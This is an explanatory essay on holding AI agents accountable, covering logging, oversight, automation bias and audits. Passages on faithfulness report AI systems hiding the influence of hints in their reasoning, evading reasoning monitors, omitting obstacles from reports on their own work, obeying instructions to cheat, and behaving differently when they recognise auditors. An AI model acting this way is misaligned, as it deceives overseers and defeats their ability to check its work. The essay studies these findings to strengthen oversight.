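The retailer runs the log, so it could rewrite the whole chain. It should therefore send the latest fingerprint every night to someone outside the company, such as its auditor, who can later check the chain against that fingerprint.

A related method, the Merkle tree, lets the retailer prove that one entry belongs to a day's log without revealing other customers' messages. The program hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint remains. With 333 decisions a day, the proof consists of the entry and about nine fingerprints.

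None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the log is complete. An auditor can look for missing payments by comparing the log with the payment company's records. Those records don't include refusals, so to find missing ones the auditor has to compare the log with the customers' incoming messages.

### Who keeps it, for how long, and who may read it

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It will apply to the first of these systems in December 2027. The records have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use started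 and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

According to *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, deployers must keep logs for at least six months, and providers must keep the logs that are under their control.

Six months is short for some disputes. A customer in England generally has six years to sue over a breach of contract, and in that time the refund agent would make 720,000 decisions. Keeping every message that long would create a large store of names, addresses and complaints that somebody could steal or misuse. The risk is greater with robots, because a robot's recorder may hold pictures and sound from someone's living room. The retailer might reasonably keep full records of refusals for longer than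 records of payments, because customers rarely dispute a refund they have received.

Customers may also have a legal right to have their data erased, but a hash chain depends on nobody removing anything. The retailer can store the messages separately and put only their fingerprints in the chain, so that deleting a message leaves the chain intact. It should add random characters to each message before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check whether the fingerprint matched.

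Fingerprints can also help with trade secrets. If the software firm doesn't want to show its default instructions to customers or competitors, it can leave a copy with a third party while the retailer logs the fingerprint of the version in use. In a dispute, an investigator bound by confidentiality can read the copy and confirm that it matches the logged fingerprint. The model company's secrets are less of an obstacle, because an investigator usually learns more from running the exact version of the model than from reading its numbers.

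### A plausible reason and the actual cause

The log may also contain the agent's own explanation, which researchers call faithful if it accurately reports what led to the output. Suppose a shop assistant has added a note to the order record calling a customer "difficult". The agent refuses her return and gives a plausible reason, the 30-day returns period. If the agent approves the same request once someone removes the note, the note made the difference, and the explanation was unfaithful because it didn't mention the note.

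*Position* (2026) describes one way to check. A tester changes the factor that the explanation presented as decisive and sees whether the model then behaves as the explanation implies. For the customer with the coffee machine, imagine these results from 100 runs each:

| Version of the request | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As logged, 42 days after purchase | 97 |
| Purchase date changed to 20 days ago | 4 |
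| As logged, with a rule on faulty goods added to the instructions | 6 |
| As logged, with the note about a "difficult" customer removed | 96 |

The agent's explanation would then be faithful, since the date made a large difference and the note made almost none, but the refusal would still be wrong. The missing rule also made a large difference, and the agent could hardly have cited a rule it never received. So a faithful explanation may not justify a decision, and someone other than the agent has to supply the standard for judging the decision.

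This kind of test doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, and the retailer can do it with an ordinary log. But the tester has to think of the right factor, and nobody would have removed the note without first suspecting it.

### Planting a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If this reasoning were reliably faithful, an auditor could simply read it. To find out, researchers plant a factor whose influence they can measure:

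1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and acknowledges the hint on 50 of them, its faithfulness rate is 25%. A model choosing among four options may pick the hinted answer by chance, so *CRoS* (2026) used open-ended questions that the model had answered correctly without the hint.

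In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in about 70% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged hints that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints that presented it as their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

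The 25% and 70% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that models improved that much in a year. For DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, Young got 74.8% instead of 39%. His hints were more explicit, his grader may have been more lenient, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. The choice of grader alone can change the result a great deal. When Young replaced a single model judge with keyword matching followed by a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from about 70% to about 83%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

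*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026) uses 1,016 pieces of reasoning from ten models that had followed a misleading hint. In 87.5% of them, the model did not acknowledge the hint. Researchers assembled this collection to test methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning, so the percentage may not be typical. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) warns that tests of faithfulness depend on particular tasks, and that training a model to do better on one measure may not help on another. A supplier who tells the retailer that its agent's reasoning is "90% faithful" should have to name the test.

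Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that the user sees. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers. A retailer that logs only the messages its agent sends to customers would lose most of this evidence. The reasoning has limits too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work which found that models sometimes settle on an answer early, then keep producing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

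### When the influence arrives through a tool

In these experiments the hint is usually in the user's message, but a refund agent also reads order records, emails and notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where the hint appears. They gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, such as her political views, and then a task on which those views might affect the answer. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails from which the model had to infer the preference.

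They then measured how often an answer matched the preference while the reasoning contained no decision to tailor it:

silent influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

If half the answers follow the preference, and its influence is stated in the reasoning for 60% of those, the rate of silent influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Some answers might have matched the preference anyway, though the researchers tried to limit this by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without the information.

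Silent influence was more common in all 15 models when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven of them and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

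Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to identify the tailored answers. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rank them correctly a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. The shop assistant's note would reach the refund agent through a tool, so the agent's reasoning may be least informative about the note's influence.

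Written reasoning that mentions the note therefore gives an auditor a good lead, which rerunning the request without the note can confirm. But the auditor learns very little if the reasoning doesn't mention the note.

### Reasons that change with the instructions

The reasons a model gives also depend on who configured it. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on inverted social rules and also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 180 responses for each model without knowing which version had produced them. The ordinary Llama model mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. After training on the inverted rules, about 85% of its reasons were self-interested. When the prompt stressed honesty and fairness, even this retrained version gave only moral reasons. A negative prompt alone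 made 85% of the ordinary model's reasons self-interested. Another model, Qwen, still gave mostly moral reasons after the training.

The models that had learned the inverted rules also gave the clearest and most consistent justifications. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people can tell something is wrong when an excuse is vague or contradictory, but find a well-structured one harder to challenge. They recommend treating a model's reasons as testimony and tracing them to the training data and instructions.

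The models had only 9 to 12 billion parameters, all the dilemmas came from two basic scenarios, and each response was a single turn, so the percentages may not carry over to a large commercial agent. The effect of the prompt still matters to the retailer, because if the software firm can make an agent sound principled by adding a paragraph to its prompt, the tone of the agent's explanations is poor evidence about its decisions. An investigator will want to see that paragraph.

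### What OpenAI reports now

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which staff instructed the models to try, and the company found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. It also said Astra was less likely than an earlier model to violate safety restrictions. According to the accompanying safety document, quoted by Gizmodo, GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and in one test the model shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told about a monitor. So a model can behave better overall while its reasoning becomes less useful to people checking it.

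A more ordinary defect is that agents can leave bad news out of reports on their own work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced these omissions.

A log helps here because it doesn't rely on the agent's summary. If the refund agent can't open a photograph of a cracked water tank and then refuses the claim, its message to the customer may not mention the photograph. A log kept by a separate program would include the failed attempt.

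### Does accountability require understanding the model?

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes the question of who is to blame for a harm from the question of who must compensate the victim. People conflate these questions when they argue, as they often do, that nobody can answer for a machine that nobody understands. The paper argues that the two questions require different information and that answering one does not settle the other.

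The refund case supports this, since nobody has to look inside the neural network to decide whether the retailer owes the customer €120 or whether the risk owner is to blame. For the refund, the customer needs to show that the machine was faulty, that she was within her rights and that the retailer refused her. To judge the risk owner, the board needs to know what error rate she accepted, which tests she ordered and what warnings she received.

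The remedy for an opaque system depends on why it is opaque. Houston's teachers couldn't check their scores because a company owned the algorithm and kept it secret, and the remedy for that is access. A neural network may remain hard to understand even for people with full access, in which case the remedy is to test how it behaves.

Understanding matters more when an agent fails in a way nobody has seen before, because whether its makers should have foreseen the failure may depend on how it arose inside the model. Engineers who don't know the mechanism may also correct the one example they have and miss others like it. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that an organisation can't explain or correct an output if it can't tell that the output is wrong. Staff can find errors in refunds by checking a sample, but finding errors is much harder when the right answer is uncertain or emerges only years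 later, as with some medical predictions.

The strongest objection is that some people are owed a reason as well as a correct result. Someone whom a court has sent to prison may fairly demand to know why, and telling her that the system is usually right and that a named official chose it would not be enough. If the system is too opaque for anyone to give her the actual reason, the official is still accountable for choosing it, and may have to admit that it was unsuitable for that decision.

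### The log entry for one refused refund

The entry for the coffee machine might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 3,192 for March; 10 March, 14:02:11 to 14:02:19 |
| Agent and authority | Refund agent 1; authorised by the head of customer service until 31 March |
| Model | Exact version and randomness setting |
| Instructions | Software firm's default text, version 3.2; retailer's returns policy, version 8; a fingerprint of each |
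| Request | Customer reports that her coffee machine has stopped working and asks for her money back |
| Tools and results | Order database: coffee machine, €120, bought 27 January. The agent has no access to repair records |
| Written reasoning | Bought 42 days ago; returns period is 30 days; refuse |
| Action | Refused €120 and sent the customer a message citing the 30-day period |
| Approval | None; the retailer requires it only for payments above €1,000 |
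| Handover to staff | None offered, none requested |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service |
| Integrity | Fingerprints of entries 3,191 and 3,192; the auditor received the day's final fingerprint at midnight |

An investigator could use it to answer some questions and would have to look elsewhere for others:

| Question | Answer from this entry |
|---|---|
| Had the customer told the agent that the machine was broken? | Yes |
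| Did a person look at the refusal? | No |
| Did the instructions cover faulty goods? | Yes or no, once someone reads the two versions listed |
| Did the 30-day period really cause the refusal? | Probably; rerunning the request with another date would test it |
| Has anyone changed the entry since? | Not if the chain matches the auditor's fingerprint |
| Was the coffee machine faulty when she bought it? | Unknown; someone has to examine the machine |
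| Why did nobody write a rule on faulty goods? | Unknown; the software firm's emails and test plans may show it |
| Had the risk owner received a warning? | Unknown; her reports and the complaints file may show it |
| How many other customers did this happen to? | Unknown; someone has to search the whole log |

The search is fairly easy to set up. Staff can look for refusals in which the customer reported a fault and the agent cited the 30-day period. If the search returned 140 entries for March and each took five minutes to check, one person would need about 12 hours.

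## Giving a person real power to intervene

Checking those 140 refusals would help the customers, but only weeks after the agent turned them away. Human oversight is meant to help sooner, by having a person watch what an AI system does and change or stop it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that this is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. He doubts that having someone review the output is enough to keep accountability intact. A reviewer may be unable to notice a mistake or do anything about it.

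### What an overseer needs

Suppose a clerk at the retailer checks refusals before they go out. She needs time, because at sixty cases an hour she can do little more than read the agent's summary. She needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as the customer's own message and the repair records. She needs to know that the 30-day period doesn't apply to faulty goods, or she will repeat the agent's mistake. She also needs the authority to pay the €120 herself, and using it must not count against her. If the retailer ranks its clerks by speed, or queries every reversal but no confirmations, she will soon confirm refusals by default.

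Refunds are easy to approve. With a more complex agent, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the person has to judge each step as an expert would, foresee side effects, follow a plan with many stages and remember what the agent has already done. The paper adds that current interfaces are not designed to support such a load on memory.

Workers often lack the authority to intervene in an AI system's decisions. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) summarises a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs, the system approved or denied a loan, and the worker only explained the result to the customer. Workers wanted a way to record facts unavailable to the system, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. In other jobs, the worker could depart from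 the system's schedule, but one participant said that doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending". The researchers chose contrasting cases, so the interviews don't show how common either situation is.

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that clinicians who use an opaque system lack the control and foresight they would need to be fully accountable. This argument is close to Matthias's about learning machines.

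### Approving, sampling and supervising

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, review a sample afterwards, or supervise the whole process with the power to stop it.

| Arrangement | When it suits | How it fails | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Actions are few, serious and hard to undo | The person approves out of habit | Payments above €1,000 |
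| Review of a sample | Decisions are many, small and correctable | The sample is too small, or misses a rare kind of error | 200 random decisions a month |
| Supervision with power to stop | The agent works fast and trouble shows in the totals | Nobody is watching, or the harm never shows in the totals | Alerts when refusals or payments rise sharply |

An approval step can let a person change an action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service for building agents that lets the user either confirm a proposed action or take back control to change its details or add information. The same document reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue, or careless approval after too many requests, as a central weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by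 wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

If 40 claims a month exceed €1,000, a clerk needs ten hours to spend fifteen minutes on each. In the same time, she could check 200 random decisions for three minutes each. Sampling can expose a pattern, such as the missing rule on faulty goods, but it won't help most of the customers whom the agent treats wrongly, because she never sees 98% of the cases. It also measures the error rate only roughly. If she finds four errors in 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, so she might not notice a rise from 2% to 3%.

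Supervision is sometimes the only option because, as Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum*, agents can act faster than a person can intercept them. The supervisor then relies on caps, automatic alerts, and a stop order that takes effect quickly.

As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to move from approving each action to supervising the agent. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's measurements of agents in use, which suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. That could be a sensible way to divide their attention, but the measurements don't establish this, because someone can interrupt often and still miss an action they needed to stop.

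### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies of it, but much of the basic evidence comes from older aviation research.

In an experiment Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks that included 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without an aid missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave wrong advice, which students followed an average of 3.92 times. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and that the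 aid could be wrong.

The students with the aid had not overrated it, either. It announced 94% of events, and they estimated about 81%. Evidently, knowing that a system makes mistakes isn't enough to make people check it. Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it, averaging 88.67 against 83.68. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it encouraged but caused a larger number of other errors, which is a reason to improve the checking before giving up the aid.

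Holding people accountable might itself reduce automation bias. In another flight simulation, in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less of this bias among participants who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites the result among possible remedies. What people have to account for presumably matters a great deal. A clerk who answers for the accuracy of her decisions has a reason to look at the order record, but judging her by the number she clears would discourage it.

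The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Even if feeling accountable does lead pilots to check more, it is harder for an employer to produce that feeling than to write accountability into a job description.

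*Check the box!* recounts that two-person crews in a flight simulation were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, while participants who had learned about the bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better. The EU's AI Act will require at least two people to separately verify a match from certain kinds of remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than a crew sitting side by side, provided the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

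### Trials with AI agents

An agent hands over finished work, which is harder to check than a gauge reading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. In two others the checks failed visibly, and in the last two the code was correct. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

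Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so a manager would learn very little by asking reviewers how sure they are. Skill mattered more, with beginners in the programming language resolving 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

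A visible failure seemed to make people careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. In the researchers' earlier interviews, a participant described the same thing happening in ordinary use: once the agent seemed to be doing a good job, "I become mindless".

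Encouragingly, the success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the rise, but a retailer could cheaply give its clerks similar feedback by telling them which of the refusals they confirmed later proved wrong.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that finds information on the web. They built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence, and tested it on 12 employees of a technology firm. Accuracy did not meaningfully change: participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. Participants found errors faster with the new interface,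 in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old.

The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent counted as met, so it could also tick requirements the agent had not met. Across the group's studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had been reasonable. A clerk who sees ticks beside "purchase date found" and "returns period applied" may also think the agent's process was reasonable in the coffee machine case.

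### Five hundred hours of checking

The retailer could have a clerk check every request. Checking 10,000 requests a month at three minutes each would take 500 hours, more than three full-time jobs. At €20 an hour, that would cost €10,000, two-thirds of the €15,000 in wages that the agent saves.

Suppose 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong, with 100 wrongful refusals and 100 payments to people who weren't entitled to them. If the clerks catch 60% of these 200 errors, they correct 120 and miss 80. Forty customers with valid claims still don't get their money, and a human clerk has now confirmed each refusal. If the clerks caught 39% of the errors, the rate in the coding trial, about 120 would remain.

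Clerks also make mistakes of their own. If they wrongly reverse 1% of the agent's correct decisions, they add 98 errors, and the total falls only from 200 to 178. The sums get worse as the agent improves:

| Agent's error rate | Errors before checking | Caught at 60% | Correct decisions reversed at 1% | Errors after checking | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 98 | 178 | €83 |
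| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | about 100 | about 120 | €333 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 12 | about 100 | about 108 | €833 |

With an agent that is wrong 0.2% of the time, universal checking by these clerks would multiply the errors by five.

The table also overstates how well the clerks would do, because it holds their catch rate at 60%. In practice, errors get harder to catch as they become rarer. A clerk who checks 20 requests an hour sees an error every two and a half hours when the error rate is 2%, but only every 25 hours when it is 0.2%. She comes to expect each decision to be right, and it nearly always is. A little over half of her reversals are justified at the 2% rate, but only about one in nine at 0.2%, so if she learns from experience, she will learn to ignore her doubts. The remaining errors are probably also the least obvious ones, since engineers will have dealt with the others.

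It makes more sense to check the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 60 of the month's 100 wrongful refusals are among the 140 refusals in which a customer reported a fault. One clerk could check those 140 in about 12 hours, at five minutes each to allow a closer look. Almost half would be wrong, which should keep her attentive, and if she caught 80% of the errors she would correct 48. Checking all 10,000 requests would take 500 hours and correct 60.

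The retailer also has to measure its clerks' catch rate. It can mix in decisions it knows are wrong, without sending them to real customers, and count how many the clerks reverse. If they reverse 30 of 50, the rate is about 60%. With test cases mixed in, the clerks also see errors more often. The retailer should tell them that some cases are tests, because a secret test would look like a way of collecting evidence against them.

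### When the person wants the wrong result

So far the overseer has been trying to get decisions right, but a manager may leave wrongful refusals alone, or quietly encourage them, because they save the retailer money. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them.

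In the first main study, 597 people did a task with ten die rolls. Each roll paid between one and six cents according to the number reported, so a false report could earn more. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and the others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write an explicit rule for every number. The figure fell to about 50% when people chose a set of examples to train the machine on, and to about 15% when they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results.

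According to the researchers, a dial lets people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in a second task about declaring income for tax.

The larger difference was that language models obeyed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. An explicit prohibition at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most, while a general reminder about fairness did much less. The sums of money were tiny, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old,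 so newer ones may refuse more.

The experiments support using explicit rules at the retailer. A manager who tells the agent to "keep refund costs down" never has to say that it should refuse customers with broken coffee machines, and can later be surprised that it did. If she has to write down when a faulty item qualifies for a refund, she must decide how to treat those customers, and the log will show what she decided. The clerk who checks refusals also shouldn't report to the manager whose budget benefits from them. A human colleague might have refused to go along with such a policy, so when an agent replaces him, someone else needs enough independence to object.

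### Laws that require a human

Governments have often required human oversight without much evidence that people can provide it. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy the first kind with an official who approves everything. The others require more of the official, but Green found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies call for.

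Green thinks human oversight policies can do harm as well as fail. They make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because having a person present gives false reassurance, and they let agencies and vendors shift blame for the harm to the officials who operate it. Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

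The flight experiments suggest, however, that people can be better off with a poorly overseen machine than without one, as the students with the faulty aid were. Green's demand for evidence allows for this, since an agency could present such a comparison. A private retailer has no electorate to consult, but it can test its clerks on known errors before it promises customers that a person checks every refusal.

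### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This kind of crumple zone protects the system and its reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, which quotes the official investigation, the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down towards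 her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video.

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Fortune reported, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber told the Board that its revised software would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

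Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The case fits Elish's idea only in part. The operator had a brake pedal and a clear duty to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a system that usually worked without her help, a task that people predictably do badly. Uber's managers decided on the staffing, the software and the safety arrangements, and none of them faced criminal charges. Given the results with two-person crews, a second operator might not have noticed the pedestrian either, but could at least have objected to the phone.

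Medsker and Virmani describe a similar danger for workers the public never sees. Companies market systems as autonomous while relying on people such as data annotators and junior operators to correct them, which can expose those workers to liability when a correction fails.

In war, the decisions are graver and the facts harder to establish. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which presents three case studies, concludes that a human in the loop can't prevent every error and that mishaps remain possible under stress even in organisations that take precautions. In 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that journalists citing American officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance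 on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir, which supplies the military's Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

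It is too early to call this a case of automation bias. Newsweek reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. But many teams can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. The statement that a human decides also doesn't specify who that person was, what information she had or whether she had time to question it.

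### When a named owner helps

Leaving nobody responsible for an AI system can be worse than naming someone, though critics of human oversight sometimes write as if naming a person merely supplies a scapegoat. If nobody is named as responsible for the refund agent, the retailer can blame the software firm and the software firm can blame the model, while the customer waits. A manager who knows in advance that she will have to explain the error rate has a reason to ask about it before the launch.

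In September 2026, 72% of the 29 respondents on an expert panel convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. SmarterArticles reports that the article on the panel recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it. A company can quickly follow the first recommendation by writing a name on a form, and it may be tempted to do nothing more.

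Naming one person as responsible for an AI agent helps if she can change how it is run. She should be able to pause the agent and decide how many people check it, or at least make a formal request that someone has to answer. She needs the measured error rates, including how many errors the checkers miss. She must accept the role before the agent starts work, because someone the company picks after an accident is simply being blamed for it. She must also be able to report bad news or suspend the agent without damaging her career.

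Naming her must not release anyone else from responsibility. Bagave and colleagues recommend joint accountability in medicine so that clinicians don't become scapegoats for systems they share with developers and hospitals. On its own, joint accountability could bring back the problem of many hands. It works better if each person answers for a separate decision. At the retailer, the clerk answers for whether she read her cases, and the head of customer service answers for the number of cases. If she asked for a second clerk and the finance manager refused, he answers for the refusal. By the same principle, whoever at Uber decided that one operator was enough would have had to explain that decision under their own name.

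## Having outsiders audit the system

Everyone who has checked the refund agent so far works for the retailer or one of its suppliers. The head of internal audit is about as independent as an employee can be, but the company she reviews pays her salary. A regulator, or a customer unconvinced by an earlier answer, may want an outsider's assessment. In an audit, someone who did not build or run a system or organisation examines it against a stated standard. A good audit gives a forum evidence it could not have got by asking the company.

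### What an audit can examine

Laws often demand an audit of an AI system while leaving it vague what the auditor should do, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes of both American and European rules. At the retailer she could examine four different things:

| Object | What the auditor does | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Reads the returns policy, the test reports and the risk owner's acceptance of a 1% error rate | Whether anyone follows the documents |
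| Processes | Interviews clerks, watches them review refusals and traces a few complaints from arrival to reply | Faults that the staff don't know about |
| Behaviour | Sends the agent test requests and reads a sample of its logged decisions | Kinds of request she didn't think to try or happen to draw |
| Effects on people | Compares refusal rates between groups of customers and asks refused customers what happened next | Whether the agent, the policy or something else caused a difference |

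An auditor who looked only at paperwork could easily pass the agent that refused the customer with the coffee machine, because nothing in the returns policy looks wrong on its own. A single test request about a broken kettle would probably expose the fault. The auditor would learn by talking to the clerks that the retailer ranks them by speed, which test requests would not reveal.

### From possible harms to published results

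Ojewale and colleagues, whose work Kun summarises, interviewed experts, reviewed 435 auditing tools and divided an audit into seven stages. For the refund agent they might go like this:

1. The auditor establishes that software decides the refunds, and lists the harms it could do, such as refusing valid claims or leaking addresses.
2. She chooses the standard, for instance the law on faulty goods.
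3. She collects information through channels the retailer provides, such as the log and a test copy of the agent.
4. She collects more from outside, such as complaints that customers have posted online.
5. She analyses how the agent performed against the standard.
6. She writes up the results so that people who are not engineers can understand them.
7. She presses for change, by taking the results to people who can bring it about.

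The fourth stage has a long history outside computing. To detect discrimination by landlords, researchers send pairs of testers who are alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, and compare how the landlords treat them over many visits. An auditor could test the refund agent the same way by submitting matched complaints under different names. She would have to buy some goods first, but the retailer could not choose which cases she saw.

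The agent shouldn't be able to tell that a request comes from an auditor. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes research published in August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which gave leading models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so an auditor can't rely on the reasoning to tell whether she has been recognised. Her test requests should look like the ones customers send, including the spelling mistakes.

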